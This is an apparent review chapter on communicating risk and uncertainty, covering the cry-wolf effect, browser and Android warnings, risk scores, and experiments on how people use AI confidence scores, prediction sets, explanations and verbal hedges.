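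According to LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a small body of research suggests that non-experts can use probabilities in forecasts effectively, contrary to what much earlier psychology implied. But an average improvement may hide large differences between people. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, considered it unclear whether all users benefit equally, and looked for cognitive and demographic factors that might matter.

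Weather is a favorable case for probability displays. "Below freezing" has an exact meaning, forecasters can check thousands of past forecasts against thermometer readings, and someone who decides whether to salt a road can see the next morning whether it would have frozen. In contrast, a chatbot user may never learn that an answer was wrong, and people can disagree about whether it was.

### False alarms

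An alarm is a risk estimate with only two values. When a danger is rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is good, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed. In experiments where more than half of the alarms were false, people tended to respond more slowly or ignore the alarms completely. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) suggest in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* that past false alarms may be an important reason the public fails to comply with weather warnings.

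*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) distinguishes how people respond when an alarm sounds, which false alarms weaken, from how far they depend on its silence, which misses weaken. In an AI display, users would learn to ignore red labels if those labels were usually wrong, and to stop depending on green labels if answers marked green turned out to be wrong. Designers of safety alarms usually prefer false alarms to misses. An AI developer with the same preference would make green labels more dependable and red labels less so.

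Ignoring an alarm can be the best choice, as in one of the earlier examples, but the user then also loses the benefit of its true warnings.

Giving people extra information to check whether an alarm is valid counters the cry-wolf effect, according to *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, 2015). In one series of laboratory experiments, the benefit depended on how busy participants were with other tasks, but not on how much effort the check took. Checking also took attention away from those tasks. The experimenters supplied the information needed for a check, but an AI user often has to find it herself.

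The other remedy is to grade the alarm by how likely the danger is. Suppose the detector in the earlier example, which gave 1,089 warnings of which 90 were true, could divide them into two grades:

| Grade | Warnings | True warnings | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 160 | 60 | 37.5% |
| Possible | 929 | 30 | 3.2% |

If a check takes 5 minutes and can prevent a loss of 60 minutes, checking is worthwhile when the risk is above 8.3%. With graded warnings, the user should therefore check the 160 marked likely and ignore the rest. Those checks take 800 minutes and prevent 3,600 minutes of losses, so she saves 2,800 minutes with an alarm that was useless to her before grading.

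People do seem able to use such grades. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey report in *Do We Really Need More Stages?* that in earlier research, three-stage alarms outperformed two-stage alarms that went off easily. With three stages, participants responded more distinctly to each stage and were better at telling true alerts from false ones. *The more the better?* compared systems with three, four and five stages. Participants made more correct decisions with four or five stages than with three, but four and five did not differ significantly. Zirk and colleagues warn that people may simplify a finer scale by responding the same way to different stages.

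These studies give some support for labeling AI outputs on a short scale instead of with an exact percentage, although they compared alarms with different numbers of stages and did not test percentages. They also took place in laboratories, where experimenters can decide how often each stage is right. With AI outputs, it may not be known how often "medium confidence" is right for a particular user's questions.

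### Warnings in web browsers

Laboratory participants know they are being watched, and little of real value depends on their choices. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) instead measured what people did after about 25.4 million full-page security warnings during ordinary use of Mozilla Firefox and Google Chrome. Nearly all of the warnings appeared in May and June 2013. The people had agreed to share usage data, so they may not represent all users.

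The study covered three kinds of warning. Malware warnings concern sites that may infect the computer, and phishing warnings concern sites that imitate others to steal passwords. Certificate warnings appear when the browser cannot confirm a site's identity. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
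| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

These rates measure how people responded to warnings, and whether a response was sensible depends on the warning. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list with almost no false entries, so people were nearly always right to heed them. A certificate problem could mean an attack or a badly configured server, and the browser usually couldn't distinguish the two. Previous research had found false certificate warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites. Many of the people who clicked through certificate warnings may therefore have made the right decision, but their number can't be determined from the data.

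The 37-point gap between the browsers' certificate warnings may not be due to design alone, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to designs and several things differed at once. Chrome blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, and the study counted only warnings that users could bypass. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 points. Firefox's warning also had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title.

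Firefox also remembered a user's decision to accept a site's certificate, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. The researchers give the example of a user who turns back at the warning for one site but clicks through to visit another nine times. She clicks through one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine of ten in Chrome (90%), although her behavior is the same in both. Approval rates for AI agents could be distorted in the same way if some tools remember permissions and others ask again.

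Extra clicks seemed to make little difference to whether people bypassed browser warnings. Bypassing a certificate warning took three clicks in Firefox, but 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks and Firefox's took one, yet people bypassed Chrome's more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click through the remaining steps. If so, asking users to confirm an AI agent's request a second time would delay them without making them think much more about it.

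The position of the information mattered more. Chrome gave the specific certificate error in the main warning, and click-through rates ranged from 57.4% for expired certificates to 81.8% for certificates from an issuer the browser did not trust. Firefox gave the error in a second window, after the user had chosen to go on, and between 80% and 88% of people confirmed their choice for nearly every type of error. Chrome users clicked the "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of certificate warnings. If an AI product puts its risk estimate behind a link, few people may see it.

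These warnings filled the page and stopped the user until she chose, so they were much harder to overlook than a percentage beside an answer. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier experiment by Serge Egelman and co-workers, in which 60 people received simulated phishing emails and saw a warning if they followed the links. The attack succeeded against 90% of the people who saw a passive warning in Internet Explorer, 45% of those who saw its interrupting warning, and none of those who saw Firefox's interrupting warning. A confidence score is usually a passive indicator, so it may work less well than the low click-through rates for full-page warnings suggest.

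Laboratory studies can overstate how often people ignore warnings. Two earlier studies tested Firefox certificate warnings much like the one in the field study and found click-through rates of 55% to 80%. In one, 46% of participants later said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The AI experiments call for similar caution, since their participants rarely bear the loss if an answer is wrong.

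People may also disbelieve a warning about a source they already trust. Chrome's malware click-through rate varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week, and Akhawe and Felt think familiar websites may explain this. If a well-known site loaded an advertisement from a malicious address, Chrome warned people about a site they trusted, and they might not believe the warning. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues used field data on the same warning and found that browsing history affected people's responses. Someone who has had many good answers from a chatbot may disbelieve a low score for the same reason.

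### Habituation

Habituation occurs when people respond less to a signal because it keeps repeating. Unlike the cry-wolf effect, it does not require false alarms. People can stop reading a warning they have seen many times, even if it is always right. The two effects can occur together and are hard to separate in ordinary use.

Chrome's certificate warnings fit this pattern. The most common error was also the one that people bypassed most often and most quickly.

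| Certificate error | Share of warnings | Clicked through | Time within which about half clicked through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Wrong site name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

Akhawe and Felt interpret these times as a sign of warning fatigue. But they compared different errors and did not track how each person's response changed after seeing more warnings. People may also have had better reasons to dismiss the most common error. Regular users of a site with an untrusted issuer see the warning on every visit, so they expect it. An expired certificate may surprise them because the site used to work.

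Interviews with phone users provide a little evidence that some people stop reading warnings they once read. In 2012, Android showed a list of the permissions an app requested, such as access to the user's contacts or location, before installing it. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, interviewed 25 users and watched them install an app. Ten knew about the list but did not look at it, and three of those ten volunteered that they used to. One woman had worried about apps that requested her location until she found that many did. About 90% of apps displayed permission warnings of some kind.

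Three people's recollections are weak evidence, but the risk they describe would apply to any estimate shown under every AI answer. An estimate that varies gives users a reason to look again, but if nearly every answer has the same green label, the label is little different from the standing notice that AI can make mistakes. Felt and colleagues recommended hiding permissions that carry no clear risk, so that the remaining warnings would keep their value. The AI equivalent would be to show an estimate only above some level of risk. That would reduce repetition, but users would have to trust that an answer without an estimate is low-risk.

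Technical skill may not protect people either. In the browser study, Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt assumed, without testing it, that Linux users are more technically skilled, and the difference did not appear for every warning. Programmers who approve an AI agent's commands might be similarly confident in their own judgment.

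### From lists of permissions to risk scores

Users also often failed to understand Android's list. Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 users besides conducting the interviews, and about 17% of people in each study looked at the permissions during an installation. Of the interviewees they could classify, 42% did not know the list existed. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

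The list was accurate, but it named resources instead of harms, so a user who read "Full Internet access" did not learn what might go wrong. Broad headings added to the confusion. Under the heading "Services that cost you money", almost as many people thought an app could charge their credit card as understood that it could make phone calls. Felt and colleagues therefore advised Google to describe possible bad outcomes. An approval prompt for an AI agent's command has the same weakness if it shows only the command.

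Some people acted on warnings without understanding them well. Five of the 25 interviewees could describe a time when they had rejected an app because of its permissions, but two of the five explained very few permissions correctly. People's accounts of their own caution can also be unreliable. In the survey, 57% said they had rejected an app for this reason, nearly three times the share who could give details when interviewed in person.

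Gates, Li and colleagues, in *Generating Summary Risk Scores for Mobile Applications*, faulted the permission list because it described each app in isolation and took too much time and technical knowledge to interpret. They proposed a single risk score, computed from an app's permissions, that users could compare across similar apps. Gates, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Risk Communication for Android Apps*, tested such scores in three studies and found that they had significant positive effects on people's choice of apps and could also make people more curious about security.

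*Effective risk communication for end users* (Chen, Gates and colleagues, 2015) describes designs that included the words "High Risk" and a row of filled circles. People saw the score while they were still comparing apps, whereas Android's list appeared after they had chosen one. AI usually gives only one answer, so a user who sees a low score can't pick a safer one and must check the answer or do without it. The app results therefore apply more closely to choosing among several AI drafts or plans than to deciding whether to use a single answer.

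The score worked better when presented as a measure of safety than as a measure of risk. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the way a safety score fits the other information in an app store, such as user ratings and popularity, where higher is better. AI outputs involve a similar choice, since the same estimate can be shown as "70% likely correct" or "30% likely wrong". But an AI answer seldom has a user rating beside it, so the advantage may not carry over.

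A single score also combines risks that people may care about differently. In *Display of Major Risk Categories for Android Apps*, Moore, Ge and colleagues gave participants separate scores for personal privacy, device stability and loss of money. A higher risk score in any of the three made people less likely to select the app. An AI agent's proposed action could also have separate scores, such as one for the chance of a mistake and one for how hard the action is to undo.

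The app studies measured which apps people chose, not whether those apps caused harm. Following a score more closely improves people's decisions only to the extent that the score corresponds to actual harm, and a score computed from permissions shows only what an app could do. The problem is greater with AI outputs, because a confidence score may not be based on anything as definite as a list of permissions.

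## Experiments that show confidence scores beside AI recommendations

The most direct tests of confidence scores use AI models that recommend one answer from a short list and display a score beside it. In most of these experiments, participants cannot look anything up, so they can only accept the AI's answer or substitute their own. The experiments therefore test whether a score helps people judge when they know better than the AI. They provide little evidence on whether it helps people decide what to check, which is the other use of a risk estimate.

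### Reliance that follows the score

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants practiced on 20 cases and then judged 40 more, using eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. They made their own prediction, received information from the AI, and then chose either their own prediction or the AI's as final. They earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

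Half the participants saw a confidence score expressed as a frequency, such as 8 correct predictions out of 10 for similar people. The researchers had checked that the model was well calibrated. They drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, which gave participants extra practice with doubtful cases and lowered the AI's accuracy from 84% to 75%. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time.

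Without scores, participants switched to the AI's prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. Showing scores made them switch much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, but made little difference when it was lower. The same pattern appeared among participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its prediction. The scores thus brought participants' reliance closer in line with the AI's reliability, as designers hope they will.

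Yet showing the scores did not make the final answers significantly more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the combined accuracy of people and AI in this experiment as 73%, slightly below the AI's accuracy alone.

### Why accuracy barely moved

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cases that were hard for people were also hard for the AI. The AI was more accurate than the participants at every confidence level, even the lowest, so rejecting a low-confidence prediction did not generally help. When confidence was high, participants seldom disagreed with the AI, so being more willing to switch to its answer changed few of their answers.

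Showing confidence scores can have only a small effect on accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a user answers 200 yes-or-no questions with an AI whose scores are calibrated. On her own, she would answer 80 of the first 100 correctly and 55 of the second 100, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's.

| | AI shows 90% (100 questions) | AI shows 60% (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 33 |
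| Only the AI right | 18 | 27 |
| Only the user right | 8 | 22 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 18 |

She disagrees with the AI on 26 questions in the first column and 49 in the second. If she ignores the score and switches at random in half of these disagreements, she gets 142.5 answers right on average, or 71.25%. If she instead switches in 80% of the high-score disagreements and 30% of the low-score ones, she gets 144.5 right, or 72.25%. This large change in her reliance raises her accuracy by only one percentage point. If she followed the AI every time, she would get 150 right, or 75%.

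An experiment with 72 people would probably miss a gain that small. With 36 participants in each half answering 40 questions each, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.7 points from chance alone. So the result is better evidence against a large improvement than against a small one.

Questions with only two answers are also an awkward test of confidence scores. A calibrated AI that picks the likelier answer never shows less than 50%, so its answer is always at least as likely to be right as the other one. A low score is therefore a reason to overrule the AI only for someone with better information. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants that advantage by using a version of the AI that did not consider marital status and telling them so. But that version was right 83% of the time in general testing, compared with 84% for the full version, so knowing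 marital status may have helped little. These participants relied on the AI about as much as the others did.

### Higher scores, stronger beliefs, similar choices

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) reports a much larger experiment that measured whether people followed the AI separately from how likely they thought it was to be right. In it, 1,224 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. For each of 40 cases, participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, gave a final answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI was right.

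Some groups saw only scores between 50% and 80%, while others saw only scores between 80% and 100% beside the same predictions. The researchers also told participants that the AI had been either 60% or 90% accurate on earlier data. After 20 cases, participants learned that the AI had got either 55% or 95% of them right.

In the first 20 cases, higher scores made participants think the AI was more likely to be right. The increase was about 7 percentage points, or 0.72 standard deviations, for the AI that was right 55% of the time. Higher scores had little or no effect on whether participants switched to the AI's answer. For this AI, the scores accounted for about 11% of the variation in participants' belief that it was right and 0.5% of the variation in switching, according to figures from Rechkemmer and Yin. In the last 20 cases, higher scores still raised belief by 0.56 standard deviations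 but had no detectable effect on choices. Switching increased by 0.75 standard deviations when participants had seen the AI get 95% right instead of 55%.

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may switch only when their belief in the AI passes some threshold. An extra 7 points would move few people past it. The belief measure may also exaggerate the change, because participants gave their estimates on the same scale as the score and may have started from the score they saw.

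The experiment does not necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that scores did affect switching, because the two studies made different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues' participants saw the full range of scores from one model and could compare a 95% case with a 55% case. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants saw only high scores or only low ones, so their experiment tests whether people follow an AI with generally high confidence more than one with generally low confidence. A product that displays a different score for each answer is closer to Zhang and colleagues' design.

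Participants also had some reason to discount these scores. Only one of the four models in the study had scores that clearly rose when its predictions were right. One set of groups saw an AI that showed at least 80% every time and got 11 of the first 20 cases right. But with so few cases, the AI's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%, so participants who judged it mainly by its record may have given that record too much weight. The patient with the grapefruit question could make the same mistake after a handful of good answers from her chatbot.

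### More accurate scores

Nizri and colleagues tested whether people would discount confidence scores less if the scores were better calibrated. They studied 150 online workers who used rain forecasts and 175 who judged loan applications. Correcting the scores reduced their calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Participants followed the predictions about as closely with the corrected scores as with the original ones, and their reported trust did not change significantly.

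This result is less surprising given that the correction moved the average score by only a few points and left the cases in nearly the same order, while participants answered on a five-point scale. Someone who sees 83% instead of 90% may well choose the same point. The further adjustment based on prospect theory made a larger difference, probably because it pushed the scores towards the extremes.

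*Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* tested a larger contrast and found a benefit. Its 130 participants monitored a model that sorted images. One version was highly confident whether it was right or wrong, and the other's confidence corresponded better to its accuracy. Participants performed better with the second version. The two experiments are compatible if users benefit from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Nizri and colleagues' correction barely affected discrimination, whereas a model that is confident about everything has very little of it.

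However, people can perform worse even when a model gives low confidence scores in the right places. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025), participants monitored image models that performed badly. When a model gave low confidence to images of a kind it had never learned to classify, participants thought better of how it worked, but they also decided faster and performed worse.

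For designers, the most important comparison is between a recommendation alone and the same recommendation with a score. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison. In the first of its two online experiments, participants who saw calibrated uncertainty information for each case made better decisions than those who saw only the AI's predictions. The second experiment found benefits from several ways of displaying the probabilities. These results are direct evidence that scores can improve decisions, so the 2020 result does not hold in every case.

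### Scores compared with explanations

Designers often consider explaining the AI's reasoning instead of stating its confidence. Bansal and colleagues compared the two with 1,626 people who judged beer reviews, judged book reviews, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each had a fair chance to correct the other. Earlier studies had seldom done this. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time, people alone 51%, and people helped by the AI about 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them accept more of its answers will raise their accuracy, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes.

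People working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone on all three tasks. Adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve their performance. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly canceled out. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining only the AI's preferred answer when confidence was high and adding the case for the alternative when confidence was low. That did not significantly improve the final answers either. Because the experiment used the confidence score as its baseline, it did not measure how much the score itself contributed.

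*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three smaller experiments with university students. In the first, 27 students tried to pick the missing panel in visual puzzles with eight options. They were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. The screen showed that the AI's past accuracy was about 76%, so the students seem to have missed much of the benefit of its answers.

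That reading is too harsh, because much of the gap between 49.8% and 76% came from the AI's own errors. The 76% was an overall accuracy figure, so it did not show the students which answers to doubt, and it probably overstated the AI's accuracy. It was roughly the average for two models, one that scored 87.9% on a general set of puzzles and another that scored 62.5% on a set of 16. In the 206 trials where a student and the AI initially disagreed, the published percentages imply that the AI was right in 108, or 52%. The students took the AI's answer in about 65% of those 108 trials, so they did reject some good advice.

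The second experiment did test a score for each answer. It divided 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave everyone ten puzzles, of which the AI got six right. Students without the AI were right 24.6% of the time. Those who saw its answer and the probability it gave to each option were right 60.5% of the time, the highest rate of the four groups with AI help. The lowest rate among those four groups was 53.5%, and none of the differences between the four were significant.

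The students could have made better use of those probabilities. After the experiment, Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the same group's answers. The rule used the AI's answer if the AI's top probability was much higher than its second-highest, and otherwise kept the student's answer.

| | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
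| Students who saw probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Rule applied to their answers | 95.0% | 31.2% | 69.5% |

The rule did better than the students only because it accepted more right answers, and it caught slightly fewer wrong ones. The students' main problem was therefore relying on the AI too little, although most worries about AI advice are about relying on it too much. The 69.5% may not hold for new puzzles, because the researchers calculated it afterwards from only 20 people's answers.

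In the third experiment, 80 students answered LSAT questions with a version of ChatGPT that was right on six out of ten. Students who also saw the model's probabilities scored 47.0%, no better than the 48.5% scored by those who saw only its answers. The model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so the probabilities were a poor guide to which answers were right. Explanations written by the model raised students' accuracy to 72.5%, above the model's own 60%.

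This result conflicts with Bansal and colleagues' finding, and the large gain needs to be replicated. Each group had only 20 students and ten questions, and Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for accuracy and error correction, which suggests a copying mistake. If the gain is real, a good explanation may help more than a poor score because it gives the reader something to check.

### Lists of possible answers

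A prediction set replaces the single answer and its score with a list of every answer the AI rates as plausible. The list gets longer as the AI's uncertainty increases. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees how often the list will contain the right answer.

Suppose a developer wants a 90% guarantee for a tool that labels animal photographs. She takes 99 photographs with known labels and, for each, subtracts from 1 the probability that the model gave the right label, so a larger result means the model did worse. She sorts the results and takes the 90th smallest, since 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that number is 0.85, the tool will list every label that the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives "wolf" 0.92 for a photograph, the list will contain only "wolf". If it gives "wolf" 0.45, "husky" 0.33, "malamute" 0.17 and "fox"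 0.05, the list will contain the first three.

With C(X) for the list, Y for the right label and α for the error rate that the developer accepts, the guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The 90% rate holds if new photographs come from the same source as the 99. Like calibration, it is an average. If 80% of the photographs are easy and their lists contain the right label 97% of the time, the lists for the hard 20% could contain it only 62% of the time and the overall rate would still be 90%.

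In a randomized experiment, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested lists of possible answers that vary in length from case to case. People were more accurate with these lists than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. The benefit must therefore have come from the varying length, which gave people information about each case. The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study benefited from the same kind of information.

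The advantage of showing people a list of possible labels may depend on how difficult the case is. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Dongping Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues found that for easy images, the lists were no better than the AI's top answer and sometimes worse. On these images, extra options mainly give people a chance to pick the wrong one. Lists, especially short ones, gave some advantage on images unlike those the model had learned from.

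*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,751 people. Participants did better when they had to choose from the AI's list of possible answers than when they could also choose an answer outside it. People evidently left the list at the wrong times. Restricting them to the list means they don't have to judge when to trust the AI, but they also can't correct it when the right answer is missing. The restriction also helps little with yes-or-no questions, where the only useful lists are "yes", "no" and both.

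### Tests with professionals

Most of these participants were online workers or students, who might use confidence scores less well than professionals would. Two small recent studies with health professionals provide little evidence that professionals use them better.

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave 16 hospital staff forecasts of how much care patients would need and how many nurses would be absent. Twelve of the participants managed wards or helped manage them. Each person used the forecasts with and without a shaded band that widened when the forecast was less certain. On a seven-point scale, their confidence in their decisions averaged 5.00 without the bands and 3.94 with them.

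The fall in participants' confidence may reflect confusion rather than a correction of overconfidence. When asked to name the days on which the forecast of care needs was most certain, they scored 0.38 on average, where 1 means naming exactly the right days. They scored 0.31 when asked for the days on which the forecast of absences was least certain. Both scores were low even though participants could click a button to read an explanation of the bands. Participants found the days that needed a change of plan almost perfectly in both versions, so the bands could do little to improve performance on that task. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the questions, so the study tests how people read such a display, not whether a real model's uncertainty would improve a hospital's schedules.

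In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with an AI's classification and an uncertainty score. The AI misclassified six of the images, and the experts agreed with it in 12 of their 30 responses to those six. Wang and colleagues conclude that scores alone do not prevent overreliance.

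The design makes that conclusion hard to judge. The researchers deliberately chose three wrong answers with high uncertainty and three with low uncertainty. Five experts who simply followed the scores would each have accepted the three low-uncertainty mistakes, making 15 acceptances, more than the 12 that occurred. The study also had no group without scores. Confidence scores don't flag mistakes the AI makes confidently, but the study can't show whether the scores made the experts more or less careful.

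### Task, skill and format

The table groups the main results by outcome. Rows one, two and four compare showing scores with showing none, row three compares high scores with low ones, and the last two rows compare better scores with worse ones.

| Experiment | Belief | Reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 72 people | Not measured | Followed the score | No significant change |
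| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles, 20 people per group | Not compared with the AI's answer alone | No significant change | No significant change |
| Rechkemmer and Yin, 1,224 people | Rose with the score | Little or no change | Not the focus |
| Rollwagen and colleagues, 16 people | Less confidence in decisions | Not measured | No significant change in reading the forecasts |
| Nizri and colleagues, 325 people | No significant change in trust | Little change from calibration alone | Not reported |
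| *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, 130 people | Not compared here | Not compared here | Better |

The effects of confidence scores vary least in what people think and most in how well they decide. Part of the difference comes from the tasks. To improve decisions, a score has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which it did not do in the LSAT experiment. The user also needs a better alternative when the score is low, which was missing in the income experiment. Prediction sets instead help by removing bad options, so they depend less on the user's own knowledge.

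Skill with numbers may matter as much as skill at the task. Rechkemmer and Yin cite research by Suresh and co-workers in which people's ability to match their trust to an AI's confidence varied with their math and logic skills. Rollwagen and colleagues describe a skin cancer screening task in which Cao and co-workers found that age and familiarity with statistics affected the quality of joint decisions. The ward managers knew scheduling very well and still misread the bands, which fits this explanation.

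The evidence on format is less clear. Cao and colleagues found that frequencies, such as "8 out of 10", helped people adjust how much they relied on the AI. But Zhang and colleagues also used frequencies and found no gain in accuracy, while Marusich and colleagues found benefits with several formats. A format that people misunderstand can certainly make a good estimate less useful, but there is less reason to think that a clear format helps when the estimate contains nothing users can act on.

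*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Whether an experiment displayed the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how the combination compared with the better of the two. Because this finding compares experiments with different tasks, models and participants, it could easily hide a benefit that appears only when the score is informative and the user knows something the AI does not.

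## Experiments that show uncertainty in answers from language models

In the experiments described so far, the AI made a single prediction, and the score referred to it. A chatbot usually writes a paragraph or more, so it is less clear what one score would refer to. Suppose the patient's chatbot replies that grapefruit juice does not affect her medicine, that the liver breaks the medicine down with a different enzyme, and that a glass a day is therefore safe. A mark of "70% likely correct" could be the chance that the advice is right or the chance that every statement in the answer is right. The second can be much lower. If an answer contains five independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 77%. She also could not tell from either score which claim to look up.

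Readers of free text also see more than a score. They may take an answer's length, detail and good writing as signs that it is correct.

### Length and fluency

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can judge a language model's answers from the text alone. Each of the 301 participants read 40 answers and estimated the chance that each was correct. The answers were to the trivia questions described earlier or to multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 each answered 350 of the multiple-choice questions. Of the participants, 122 saw the models' default explanations.

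For GPT-3.5, these participants' estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 10 points for the model's internal confidence. Most of the error came from overestimating the answers' accuracy. The calibration gap was much smaller for the trivia answers, about 2 points, but people were still barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The other 179 participants saw explanations in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text did not help them identify which answers were correct. Their AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

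Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people were reading shallowly and using length as a cue. They suggest, but did not test, that training may make the problem worse, because developers often train models on human preferences and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations.

Experienced people also respond to surface features. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 skilled trivia players who competed in teams and saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI systems. The researchers measured 57 features of the explanations and compared those that predicted a correct answer with those that predicted which answer the players chose.

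The best predictors of a correct answer were a language model's ratings of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). The players' choices depended more on whether the explanation contained quotations (70%) and on overlapping words (63%). Only grounding in evidence ranked highly as a predictor of both correctness and the players' choices. The players therefore had some reason to look for quotations, although quotations are easier to produce than sound arguments.

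Neither study isolates the effect of fluency. In the first, the models wrote each length of explanation separately, so the content changed along with the length, and the tournament was observational. The evidence is strong that length raises confidence, but only indirect about the effect of good writing.

### Wording that expresses doubt

A chatbot can also state its confidence in words, and people respond strongly to these words. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and co-workers tested many such phrases in a simulated trivia task. The table gives a selection.

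| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied less on "I'm pretty sure" than on "I would answer", which states no level of confidence. A designer who used "pretty sure" for answers with above-average confidence could therefore lead people to reject answers she meant to recommend. Every percentage for the tested phrases is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. The task did not use real model outputs, so it shows how people interpret the phrases but not whether hedges help them find errors.

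Whether a hedge is in the first person may also matter. Sunnie Kim and co-workers (2024) tested hedges in answers to medical questions. According to a summary by Villavicencio and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, and the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. One possible reason is that readers take the impersonal version to mean that the science is unsettled, which would be no reason to doubt this chatbot in particular.

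Hedges are most useful when they appear on doubtful answers. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit of using the model's internal confidence to choose among their three opening phrases, which ranged from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". For GPT-3.5, the best cut-offs between the phrases were 65% and 75% confidence. In the table, lower calibration error (ECE) and higher AUC are better.

| Model and measure | Model's internal confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
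|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Small GPT-4o, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Small GPT-4o, AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Matched wording improved people's judgments on both measures for all three models. On the trivia questions, people's estimates became better calibrated than the model's own confidence, which was somewhat too low.

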